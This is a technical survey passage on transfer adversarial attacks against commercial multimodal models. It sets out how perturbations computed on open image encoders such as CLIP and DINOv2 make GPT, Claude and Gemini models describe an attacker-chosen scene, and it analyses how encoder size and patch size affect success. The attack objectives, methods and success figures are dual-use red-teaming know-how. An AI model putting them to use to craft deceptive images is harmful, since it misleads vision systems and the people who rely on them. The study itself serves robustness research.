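# Surrogate encoder size, resolution and patch size in attacks on frontier multimodal models

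## How an open image encoder is used to attack a commercial model

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. As with earlier image classifiers, someone who has the model's internal weights can calculate small pixel changes that leave a photograph looking much the same to a person but make the model describe a different scene. The weights of commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so an outsider cannot do this calculation on them directly. In a transfer attack, the outsider does it on a small open model, called the surrogate, and then shows the altered picture to the commercial model, called the target.

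Transfer attacks mostly failed against commercial systems for some years. Then *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which alters images using three open encoders, and reported that the altered images led OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe a scene the attackers had chosen in 95 cases out of 100. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that its successor, M-Attack-V2, reached 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

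Anyone can download the surrogates in this work. The smallest has fewer than 90 million parameters and the largest fewer than two billion. They also differ in patch size, input resolution and training data. Knowing which of these differences makes an attack transfer would help in judging how much an attacker needs, but the published experiments settle this less directly than one might expect.

### From pixels to a description

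An image encoder is the part of a multimodal model that turns a picture into numbers. Nearly all the encoders in this literature are vision transformers. The software first resizes the picture to a fixed square, often 224 pixels on a side, and cuts it into smaller squares called patches. The size of the full square is the input resolution. An encoder's name usually gives the patch size. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer of size class B ("base") with patches 32 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel picture yields 7 × 7 = 49 patches, while ViT-B/16 yields 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch becomes a vector, and a stack of layers mixes the vectors, so the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the ear beside it. The encoder finally outputs a single vector for the whole picture, called its embedding.

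Embeddings are useful because of how the encoders are trained. OpenAI trained CLIP, a family of encoders released in 2021, on pictures with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce an embedding, and minimizing the training loss moves a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Pictures that people would caption similarly therefore end up with embeddings that are close together. Google's SigLIP encoders are trained similarly, but with a different loss. Meta trained its DINOv2 encoders on pictures without captions.

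In a multimodal model, the encoder passes its vectors (usually one per patch, rather than the single summary) to a language model, which has no other access to the picture. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaVA, Flamingo, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 as models that join a CLIP image encoder to a language model. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the encoder's output is close to its output for a child eating cake, the language model will write about a child and a cake, however good it is at language.

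More reasoning after that point seems to help little. Li and colleagues succeeded 94% of the time against OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and 95% of the time against GPT-4o. They suggest that the two models have similar vision components and that the reasoning takes place in text. Zhao and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time against o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In one type of response, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain, inspected it, and still gave an answer close to the scene the attackers had chosen.

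A picture altered on one encoder can mislead another even though their weights differ and their embeddings may have different lengths. CLIP B/32 embeddings have 512 numbers and CLIP L/14 embeddings have 768, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. The usual explanation is that encoders trained on large collections of everyday images come to rely on similar visual features, so a faint pattern with the features of a cake will register as cake-like in many of them. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it has not been confirmed. Their analysis of failed attacks is consistent with it. The failed perturbations resembled uniform noise with little structure, and the targets often described the images with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For three earlier attack methods, such vague answers made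 up between 6% and 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, and between 45% and 76% on Gemini 2.0. In these cases the altered pixels had some effect on the target but did not convey the content that the attackers wanted.

Shared training data is another reason to expect some resemblance among the open encoders. Many of them learned from image-caption pairs that LAION, a group that builds open image-text datasets, gathered from the web and filtered using OpenAI's open encoder CLIP B/32. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022), which announced three of the larger encoders, mentions this filtering.

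### The objective

The attacker starts with two pictures. One is the clean picture $x$ that will carry the alteration. The other, $y$, shows what the target is to report. The papers call $y$ the "target image"; "intended image" avoids confusion with the target model. Write $f$ for the surrogate encoder and $\delta$ for the perturbation, that is, the list of changes to the pixel values of $x$. The attack then looks for

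$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CS}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad \mathrm{CS}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

CS is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, on a scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16, the usual figure in these papers, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

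Such small changes can be enough to make the surrogate match a picture of a dog to a cake, because the attacker can adjust every value in the picture, and a 224-pixel colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. Because the surrogate's weights are open, the attacker can use calculus to find which way to move each value to raise the similarity. The attacker moves all the values a little, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The commercial model is not used in this process and receives only the finished picture. With several surrogates, the attacker maximises the average of their similarities.

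M-Attack adds random cropping. At each step it enlarges a random part of the altered picture to full size and compares the result with the intended image or a part of it. This forces the perturbation to contain recognisable content in many overlapping regions. When Li and colleagues stopped cropping the altered picture, most attacks failed.

In the same experiment, matching whole pictures produced the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the targets. A perturbation can score well by exploiting quirks of the surrogate that no other encoder shares. The similarity that the attacker maximises is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and the properties of a surrogate have to be judged by attack success on the target.

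The budget also strongly affects the success rate. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 26% of the time at a budget of 4, 82% at 8 and 95% at 16, so success rates for different surrogates are comparable only at the same budget. Zhao and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by showing ten groups of participants a mix of clean and altered pictures and asking them to label each one. The participants, who knew that some of the pictures had been altered, picked out 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 and about 27% at 8.

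### How the experiments count a success

Both M-Attack papers base their main results on 100 pairs of images, each made up of a clean image and a target image. The clean images come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each pair counts for one percentage point, so differences of a few points between surrogates mean little.

The attack success rate (ASR) is based on comparing two descriptions by the target model, one of the altered picture and one of the intended picture. A language model judges how similar the two texts are, from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the rating exceeds 0.3. Li and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore fine detail and to give ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but otherwise differ. An ASR of 95% therefore means that 95 of every 100 descriptions at least matched the intended theme, which is a much weaker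 result than 95 accurate descriptions of the intended picture.

The keyword matching rate (KMR) is stricter about content. People write a few keywords for each intended picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks which of them, or near synonyms, occur in the target's description of the altered picture. The papers report the share of pictures that reach each of three levels: a quarter of the keywords, half of them, or all. With three keywords, these levels require one, two and three matches. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the keyword matching and checked a fifth of the matches by hand, while Zhao and colleagues use GPT-6.1 Sol for both measures in their main results.

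The two measures can differ widely for the same attack. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, the ASR was 95%, while the KMR was 82% at the lowest level, 54% at the middle one and 13% at the highest. GPT-4o's descriptions usually matched the general subject of the target image but seldom included every element.

The lowest KMR level also has a floor of roughly 13% to 15%, which an attack scores even when it does nothing. AttackVLM, an older method that matches whole pictures on a single surrogate, scored in that range on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, although its ASR on both was 3% or less. Presumably a common keyword such as "person" sometimes matches by luck.

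### The open encoders

The table lists the encoders that come up most often. Beaumont gives the parameter counts for the CLIP encoders up to g/14, and Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, gives the count for bigG/14. All counts exclude the text encoder, which this kind of attack does not need. Beaumont's figures for B/32, B/16 and L/14 are for LAION's copies of OpenAI's designs. The copies should match the originals in size, and Wortsman reports the same 303.97 million for OpenAI's original L/14. The figure for L/14 at 336 pixels adds the extra position vectors that a larger grid of patches requires. Counts marked "about" are nominal sizes.

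| Encoder | Image-encoder parameters (millions) | Patch size (pixels) | Input resolution (pixels) | Number of patches | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 87.85 | 32 | 224 | 49 | OpenAI, 400 million image-text pairs |
| CLIP B/16 | 86.19 | 16 | 224 | 196 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
| CLIP L/14 | 303.97 | 14 | 224 | 256 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
| CLIP L/14 at 336 | 304.3 | 14 | 336 | 576 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
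| CLIP H/14 | 632.08 | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| CLIP g/14 | 1,012.65 | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| CLIP bigG/14 | 1,844.9 | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| SigLIP So400m | about 400 | 14 | 384 | 729 | WebLI (Google's web image-text data) |
| DINOv2 S | about 21 | 14 | 224 | 256 | Images without captions |
| DINOv2 B | about 86 | 14 | 224 | 256 | Images without captions |
| DINOv2 L | about 300 | 14 | 224 | 256 | Images without captions |

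LAION-2B is the English subset of LAION-5B and contains about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. So400m also exists in a 224-pixel version, and DINOv2 encoders accept resolutions other than the common one given here.

Huang and colleagues say that architecture, training objective and training data can affect how well a perturbation transfers from surrogate to target. The encoders in the table usually differ in several of these factors at once. Compared with B/32, g/14 has more than eleven times as many parameters and five times as many patches, each 14 pixels on a side instead of 32, and it was trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's private collection. So400m differs from every CLIP encoder in size, resolution, data and loss function.

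M-Attack, whose results are among the best known, uses B/32, B/16 and g/14 as surrogates. When Li and colleagues removed g/14, success fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. They attribute g/14's contribution to its having the smallest patches. That may be right, but g/14 is also by far the largest of the three and the only one trained on LAION-2B, as its *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* confirms, so size or training data could also explain the drop. B/16 has patches almost as small, yet removing it lowered success on GPT-4o by only ten points, which patch size alone does not easily explain.

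The effect of size is hard to isolate even when patch size and resolution stay fixed. L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14 increase in size, but LAION also trained them differently. It trained H/14 on 32 billion samples and g/14 on only 12 billion, because the team wanted a cheaper run while it dealt with unstable training. As a result, g/14 classifies ImageNet photographs slightly less accurately than H/14 (76.6% against 78.0%), despite having 60% more parameters. Wortsman describes a recipe for bigG/14 that discarded half of the patches at random during most of the training and then averaged the weights of three versions of the model. H/14 and LAION's own L/14 are the best-matched pair, because they were trained on the same dataset and the same number of samples.

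Encoder names can also mislead. "B/32" denotes a shape shared by several sets of weights: OpenAI's original, a LAION copy trained on a dataset of 400 million pairs, and another trained on LAION-2B. Zhao and colleagues use OpenAI's B/32 and the LAION-2B copy as separate surrogates. Their "G/14" is bigG/14, a different encoder nearly twice the size of the g/14 in the first M-Attack paper.

### Comparisons that change almost one thing

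OpenAI's B/32 and B/16 are the pair to compare for patch size. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, both have 12 layers of width 768, produce embeddings of 512 numbers, take 224-pixel pictures and were trained with the same learning rate. B/32 has 1.66 million more parameters because its first layer takes larger patches, so if B/16 transfers better, a larger parameter count cannot be the reason. The number of patches does rise from 49 in B/32 to 196 in B/16, but no experiment could avoid this, because at a fixed resolution the patch size determines the number of patches.

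Comparing the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of L/14 helps test the effect of resolution. Both have 24 layers, the same width and the same patch size. OpenAI trained the 336-pixel version at a learning rate twenty times lower, which suggests a short continuation of the existing model's training. *un$^2$CLIP* (2025), a paper on improving CLIP's grasp of visual detail, paired each version's image encoder with the other's text encoder. The two hybrids scored 75.4% and 76.5% on one classification test, against 76.6% for the unmixed 336-pixel model, so the two versions must place pictures and captions in nearly the same embedding space. Different learned concepts are therefore unlikely to explain a difference in how well attacks transfer from the two versions. The patch footprint, which is the width of a patch measured on the original picture, still could. On a 224-pixel original, a patch covers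 14 pixels in the 224-pixel version but about 9 in the 336-pixel version, because the software enlarges the picture first.

DINOv2 S, B and L, which Zhao and colleagues include among their candidate surrogates, come closest to a controlled comparison of encoder size. All three use 14-pixel patches, and the parameter count rises roughly fourteenfold from S to L. From S to B, the layers become wider but their number stays at 12. From B to L, they become wider again and their number doubles, so a difference between B and L could come from width, depth or both. Because DINOv2 was trained without captions, a trend across its three sizes may not hold for the CLIP encoders that most of these attacks use.

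## Number of parameters in the surrogate encoder

An attacker who can download any of these encoders might choose the largest. Size should help if larger open encoders resemble the encoders inside commercial models more closely than small ones do, and if an altered picture transfers better the more the surrogate resembles the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) attacked from six CLIP encoders and found that the largest worked best, which they wrote "may relate to model size".

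The first premise is plausible because larger encoders tend to recognise pictures more accurately and companies can afford to train them. Nobody outside the companies can compare an open encoder with a secret one, so the best available test uses a large open encoder as a stand-in for the target. The second premise depends on what "resemblance" means, which a little algebra helps clarify.

### Shared and private directions

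Consider one small step of the attack. Let $g_s$ be the gradient on the surrogate, meaning the direction in pixel space that raises the similarity to the intended picture fastest, and let $g_t$ be the same thing on the target. If the attacker moves a short distance $\eta$ along $g_s$, the similarity on the target changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\|g_t\|\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

For a given target, then, transfer is proportional to the cosine between the two gradients. Now split $g_s$ into a part $u$ that points the same way as $g_t$ and a remainder $v$ at right angles to it. The cosine becomes

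$$\cos(g_s,g_t)=\frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}}.$$

If $v$ is as long as $u$, the target's similarity rises 71% as much as it would from a step along the target's own gradient. If $v$ is three times as long as $u$, it rises 32% as much. Real attacks take many steps and limit the change in each pixel instead of the total distance, so the formula is only a guide.

A larger encoder can learn more of the features that a commercial encoder also uses, which would lengthen $u$, but it can also learn more features and quirks that no other encoder shares, which would lengthen $v$. The argument against choosing the largest surrogate is that the attack may use much of its pixel budget on directions that affect only the surrogate. Random cropping only partly solves this problem. Zhao and colleagues average gradients over several crops, which cancels whatever is peculiar to one crop, but a quirk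 of the encoder can recur in every crop and survive the averaging.

Two encoders can also produce similar outputs for ordinary photographs and still have poorly aligned gradients. Only attacks can therefore establish the kind of resemblance that the second premise needs, even if large encoders have similar accuracy or embeddings.

### The M-Attack-V2 transfer matrix

Zhao and colleagues provide the widest comparison of single surrogates. They used each of ten open encoders as the surrogate on 1,000 images and measured the effect on the other nine. They left out M-Attack-V2's averaging over crops and its extra target images so that the differences would come from the encoders.

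In the resulting matrix, each row is a surrogate and each column is an encoder that the altered pictures were meant to mislead. Each entry appears to be the cosine similarity between the column encoder's embeddings of the altered picture and the intended picture. A higher entry means better transfer, but an entry of 0.40 does not mean that 40% of attacks succeeded.

The table below gives the published average for each surrogate in three families. The last column recalculates this average from the published entries for the seven encoders outside the surrogate's own family.

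| Surrogate | Parameters (millions) | Published average | Average outside its family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP B/32 | 88 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| LAION CLIP B/16 | 86 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| LAION CLIP L/14 | 304 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI CLIP B/32 | 88 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI CLIP B/16 | 86 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 304 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 S | about 21 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 B | about 86 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
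| DINOv2 L | about 300 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The second average is needed because each surrogate's published average omits its own column, and some columns are much lower than others. The mean entry is 0.49 in the column for BLIP-2, an open multimodal model, but 0.29 in the column for LAION's B/32 and about 0.22 in the DINOv2 columns. The published average for B/32 therefore omits B/32 itself, the most resistant CLIP encoder, while the average for LAION's L/14 includes it. When both are averaged over the same seven targets, L/14 moves from slightly behind B/32 to slightly ahead.

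Adding parameters does not consistently improve transfer. Going from base size to L/14 raises transfer by 0.02 in the LAION family and lowers it by about 0.06 in the OpenAI family, but the patch size also changes in both cases. In DINOv2, where the patch size stays at 14 pixels, transfer falls as the encoder grows, mostly between B and L. DINOv2 S, with about 21 million parameters, has a higher published average than OpenAI's L/14, which has over fourteen times as many.

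Training matters at least as much as size. OpenAI's L/14 and LAION's L/14 are the same size, but they average 0.28 and 0.39 on the eight encoders both were tested against. This gap is larger than any that comes from changing size within a family.

Some individual entries fit the idea of private directions. Pictures altered on DINOv2 S scored 0.38 on DINOv2 L, but pictures altered on L scored only 0.12 on S. S does not seem to be hard to influence in general, since the six CLIP surrogates averaged 0.21 on S and 0.14 on L. LAION's B/32 reached 0.27 on S, which made it a better surrogate for S than DINOv2 L was, even though it learned from captions and has patches more than twice as wide as DINOv2's. Belonging to the same family is evidently a weak guide to whether two encoders' gradients agree.

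The matrix also includes one large target, BLIP-2's image encoder, which has about a billion parameters and is the closest of the targets to a big commercial encoder. The best attack on it came from LAION's L/14, which scored 0.61, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 for LAION's two base-size encoders. This fits the argument for larger surrogates, but the other families don't show the same pattern. OpenAI's L/14 scored 0.48, between the scores of OpenAI's two smaller encoders, and DINOv2 L did worse than DINOv2 S and B.

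As a surrogate, BLIP-2 averaged only 0.32. Three of the four encoders in the matrix with about 300 million parameters or more have the three lowest averages. Zhao and colleagues dropped two of those three, BLIP-2 and DINOv2 L, because both transferred poorly.

The matrix has no rows for H/14 or bigG/14, although both are candidate surrogates and bigG/14 is in the final ensemble. The largest CLIP encoder it includes is L/14, which is about a sixth of the size of bigG/14, so it cannot show the effect of using larger CLIP encoders.

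### The 2023 comparison of CLIP sizes

The older study by Inkawhich and colleagues does include H/14. Its attack pushed the embedding of the altered picture as far as possible from that of the original, in any direction rather than toward a chosen picture, with a budget of 16. The surrogates were three OpenAI and three LAION encoders. The targets were the same six plus two large convolutional LAION encoders, which process the picture with sliding filters instead of a grid of patches. Each target classified the altered pictures.

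The table gives the accuracy that remained, averaged over the seven encoders other than the surrogate. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Pet breeds | Foods | 20 ImageNet classes | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32 | 49.9% | 17.8% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI B/16 | 46.1% | 13.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| OpenAI L/14 | 57.6% | 19.7% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| LAION B/32 | 31.6% | 13.6% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
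| LAION L/14 | 19.4% | 7.2% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| LAION H/14 | 16.4% | 5.5% | 39.8% | 26.6% |

The comparison between LAION's L/14 and H/14 deserves the most weight because they are the best-matched pair. H/14 has about twice as many parameters, and attacks from it left accuracy 1.7 to 5.4 points lower on all four tasks. The averages again cover slightly different targets, but H/14 still did better on the pet task when only the six encoders that both attacks had to mislead were counted: 18% accuracy remained after its attacks, compared with 21% after attacks from L/14. This is the cleanest evidence in favour of larger surrogates, and the effect is small.

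The larger drop from LAION's B/32 to L/14 is harder to interpret because the patches also shrink from 32 to 14 pixels. In the single-target results on the pet task, attacks on the larger of the two convolutional encoders left 65% accuracy when they came from B/32, 35% from L/14 and 27% from H/14. Against OpenAI's B/32, however, LAION's B/32 was the strongest surrogate, leaving only 4% accuracy, while L/14 and H/14 left 26% and 24%. Because L/14 and H/14 did almost equally well there, the small encoder's advantage probably came from sharing the target's patch size rather than from having fewer parameters.

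OpenAI's L/14 was the weakest surrogate in its family, as it was in the M-Attack-V2 matrix three years later. Part of the reason may be that the attack did not fully succeed on the surrogate itself. When Inkawhich and colleagues tested each surrogate on the pet pictures altered to fool it, OpenAI's L/14 still classified 7.0% correctly, compared with 1.7% for OpenAI's B/32, 1.2% for OpenAI's B/16 and 0.5% for LAION's L/14. Pictures altered using LAION's L/14 also reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's B/16 to 11%, while those altered using OpenAI's L/14 left it at 43%. Sharing training data with the target model therefore cannot explain LAION's lead.

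The effect of encoder size also depends on the measure. Inkawhich and colleagues recorded how often a detector for unfamiliar images rejected the altered pictures. On foods, it rejected 92%, 90% and 91% of the attacks made with LAION's B/32, L/14 and H/14, respectively.

These results are for untargeted attacks, which only have to move an image away from its original meaning. Targeted attacks, which make a model report a particular scene, are harder because the perturbation has to reach one region of the target model's embedding space rather than any wrong one. An encoder that is good for untargeted attacks may not be as good for targeted ones. All eight target models were also open CLIP encoders, and LAION had trained five of them.

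### Single encoders against commercial models

Both M-Attack papers tested single surrogates of very different sizes against commercial models, but they used AttackVLM, the older whole-picture method. The surrogates were B/16, B/32 and a LAION encoder that Li and colleagues identify as g/14, with just over a billion parameters. Each had an ASR of 2% or less on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues found rates between 0% and 5% on six newer models.

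They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of images for five of those models, with these results:

| Surrogate | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| CLIP B/32 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| LAION encoder | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The successes are probably due to chance rather than the attack, so they do not show that a twelvefold increase in parameters makes no difference. The scoring rule is lenient, so some unrelated pictures will pass by luck. If the perturbation caused these successes, they should become more common as its budget grows. But at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, AttackVLM scored 2%, 1% and 2% on GPT-4o, and exactly the same on GPT-6 Astra.

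Because every surrogate is at this floor, a large difference between them could go undetected. Suppose that pictures altered on g/14 moved the target's embedding twice as far towards the intended scene as pictures altered on B/32. If neither moved it far enough to change the description, both would score about 2%. Sampling error is also a problem in the smaller tests, since a true rate of 2% on 100 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 1,000-pair test is precise enough that the gap between B/16 and B/32 on Grok 4.7 looks real, but those two encoders are almost the same size.

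Another method, SGHA-Attack, gives similarly low results. Zhao and colleagues ran it with B/32 alone and got no more than 2% on any of the six commercial models. Averaging over B/16, B/32 and the much larger L/14 raised the maximum only to 4%.

A stronger attack could reveal differences between encoder sizes. Li and colleagues report that M-Attack's success fell by about 40% when they used one encoder instead of the ensemble, but stayed far above the floor. Running that single-encoder version on L/14, H/14 and bigG/14 in turn would test the effect of size much better than the AttackVLM rows do.

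### A universal perturbation from one small encoder

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the floor does not limit what a small encoder can do. Its attack, UnivIntruder, uses a single LAION-trained CLIP B/32 to produce a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. The attacker specifies the target with a word, such as "hen", rather than an image.

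The method compares changes in embeddings. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ a training picture with label $y$, $\tau$ the pattern and $y_t$ the word that the target should report. The attack looks for a pattern that makes

$$E_I(x+\tau)-E_I(x)\quad\text{point in the direction of}\quad E_T(y_t)-E_T(y).$$

Adding the pattern should change the picture's embedding in the way that replacing the old label with "hen" changes the text's embedding. Subtracting the clean picture's embedding removes features that the training pictures share, such as a colour cast. The loss also pushes the pattern away from a list of competing labels. During optimisation, random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and blocked-out rectangles prevent the pattern from relying on one exact arrangement of pixels.

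For the commercial models, Xu and colleagues added a "hen" pattern with a budget of 16 to 100 photographs and asked each model to classify the picture concisely. They sorted the answers as follows:

| What the answer named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the original subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
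| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

UnivIntruder counted the first two rows as successes, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. If an answer has to name the hen alone, the rates are 52%, 34% and 16%. Neither count is equivalent to the ASR in the M-Attack papers, where a judge compares two full descriptions, so M-Attack's 95% on GPT-4o and UnivIntruder's 54% measure different things. UnivIntruder has to use one pattern for every photograph, which is harder, but the pattern only has to convey one familiar object.

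The success rate also depends on the choice of object. In tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 32, "hen" was the most successful of the five words tried. It worked 70% of the time on average, while "Labrador retriever" worked 23% of the time. The rates on commercial models might have been much lower with a different word.

Still, 16% is well above what AttackVLM achieved with a billion-parameter surrogate. The classifier tests suggest that the difference comes from the method. With the same B/32 surrogate, three earlier attacks averaged 9%, 11% and 28%, while UnivIntruder averaged 70%. When Xu and colleagues removed the random transformations from their own attack, its success on four types of classifier fell to between 0.4% and 12%. These changes didn't alter the parameter count, yet they affected the result far more than any change of size described above.

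Xu and colleagues also tried other surrogates, though only against the ImageNet classifiers. CLIP B/32 averaged 70%, ImageBind 65% and SigLIP 52%. ImageBind, a Meta model that embeds pictures, sound and other data in one space, uses LAION's H/14 as its image encoder, so this result indirectly compares B/32 with an encoder seven times as large. The smaller encoder did slightly better on average, but ImageBind was ahead on three of the seven types of classifier. B/32 was far ahead on vision transformers, at 63% against 39%. Two of the four vision transformers had 32-pixel patches, so matching patches may have helped B/32 here as well. The SigLIP result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because SigLIP also differs from CLIP in its training loss and data.

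### Changing one surrogate in a set of four

Some of the trials Zhao and colleagues used to choose their ensemble come closer to the original question, because they used a strong attack on commercial models. Two sets of four surrogates differed only in whether they contained DINOv2 S or the larger DINOv2 B. With the larger encoder, the ASR rose from 97% to 98% on GPT-4o, from 59% to 63% on Claude 3.7 and from 90% to 96% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used 100 pairs, so sampling error could account for each of these increases. The stricter keyword matching rates show no consistent gain. The share of pictures with every keyword matched fell on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 but rose on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

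The best available evidence on bigG/14 comes from a second swap, in which it replaced LAION's B/16, a model with about one twentieth as many parameters. The ASR stayed at 99% on GPT-4o, fell from 68% to 67% on Claude 3.7 and rose from 90% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of pictures with every keyword matched rose on all three models, from 26% to 40% on GPT-4o, 7% to 11% on Claude 3.7 and 16% to 22% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra parameters may help the altered picture convey more detail from the intended scene, even when the general theme was already conveyed.

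That reading needs some caution because the patches also became two pixels narrower and LAION trained bigG/14 by a different recipe. The increase on GPT-4o is only about twice its standard error if we treat the two runs as independent, and Zhao and colleagues adopted the set with bigG/14 because it performed well in these same trials. When they tested pairs of encoders with the same patch size, the pair containing bigG/14 did no better overall than a pair of base-size encoders. However, the other three surrogates in each set of four were the same, which may have hidden part of the effect that a larger encoder would have on its own.

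## Patch size

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on Claude 3.7 succeeded 70% of the time when they used two small encoders with 32-pixel patches, and 16% of the time with two equally small encoders with 16-pixel patches. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 16-pixel pair did better. No published change in parameter count alone has produced a gap as large as the one on Claude.

### How the patch grid shapes a perturbation

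A vision transformer's first layer handles each patch separately. A patch with a side of $P$ pixels contains $3P^2$ numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Write them as a list $p$. The layer multiplies $p$ by a fixed matrix $W$ to get the patch's vector $t=Wp$. If $S$ is the similarity that the attacker wants to raise, the chain rule gives the gradient on the pixels of one patch:

$$\nabla_p S = W^{\top}\,\nabla_t S.$$

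The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, and $W$ is the same for every patch. The image gradient therefore consists of square tiles that combine the same patterns, each with its own weights, and it need not be smooth where tiles meet.

Patch size affects how much of the information in each patch $W$ can preserve. In B/32, $W$ reduces the 3,072 numbers in a patch to 768, so at least three quarters of the independent ways to change a patch have no effect on its vector. In B/16, a patch and its vector both contain 768 numbers, so $W$ need not lose any information. The same is true of the larger CLIP encoders with 14-pixel patches, where a patch contains 588 numbers and its vector contains more than 768. B/32 probably keeps the broad shapes and colours in each patch, since these account for most of the variation in photographs, but none of the attack papers tests this.

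If B/32 keeps mainly broad patterns, its gradients will also be mainly broad, while B/16 and the encoders with 14-pixel patches can add fine texture. Smaller patches also let the attack place content more precisely, on a 14 × 14 grid for B/16 instead of a 7 × 7 grid for B/32.

Li and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they plotted perturbations from single encoders at five times their real strength. Judging by eye, they found that encoders with 14- and 16-pixel patches produced finer detail, while B/32 produced better overall structure. Patch size isn't the only influence on texture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues introduced O-Attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026). It uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but also matches the outputs of layers before the last. In three example pairs, they found M-Attack's perturbations comparatively fragmented or full of irregular fine patterns,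 while O-Attack's showed clearer outlines of the intended objects.

The loss of detail in B/32 might also explain why, in the M-Attack-V2 transfer matrix, attacks from the two B/32 encoders scored 0.53 to 0.61 on the two B/16 encoders, but attacks in the other direction scored only 0.27 to 0.39. An encoder with small patches can respond to a broad pattern that covers several of them, whereas B/32 may hardly respond to fine texture inside one of its patches.

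### Gradients that change when the picture shifts

The patch grid is fixed, so moving the picture by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch. A sideways shift of 4 pixels moves an eighth of the pixels in each 32-pixel patch into the next patch, and a quarter of the pixels in each 16-pixel patch. This changes the patch vectors and how the later layers mix them, which can change the gradient across the whole picture.

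Zhao and colleagues measured the size of this effect by taking two random crops of the same altered picture, holding the intended picture fixed and comparing the two gradients over the area the crops shared. Gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap, defined as the shared area divided by the total area the two crops cover, dropped under 0.8. For two square crops 200 pixels wide, a sideways shift of about 22 pixels reduces the overlap to about 0.8. In M-Attack, which also takes a new crop of the intended picture at each step, successive gradients had a similarity close to zero.

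By contrast, the gradient pattern of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, so when the image shifts, their responses largely shift with it.

A moving grid should weaken fine detail most. If a pattern of stripes with wavelength $\lambda$ shifts by $s$ pixels, its correlation with the original is $\cos(2\pi s/\lambda)$. After a 4-pixel shift, the correlation is 0.92 for a wavelength of 64 pixels but −1 for a wavelength of 8 pixels. At the shorter wavelength, the original and shifted patterns would cancel if added. An attack that sums gradients from many crops will therefore tend to accumulate broad patterns and lose some of the fine ones.

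M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops before each change to the picture. Suppose that two single-crop gradients have similarity $c$ and that the parts peculiar to each crop are unrelated. Two averages over $K$ separate crops then have a similarity of roughly

$$\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

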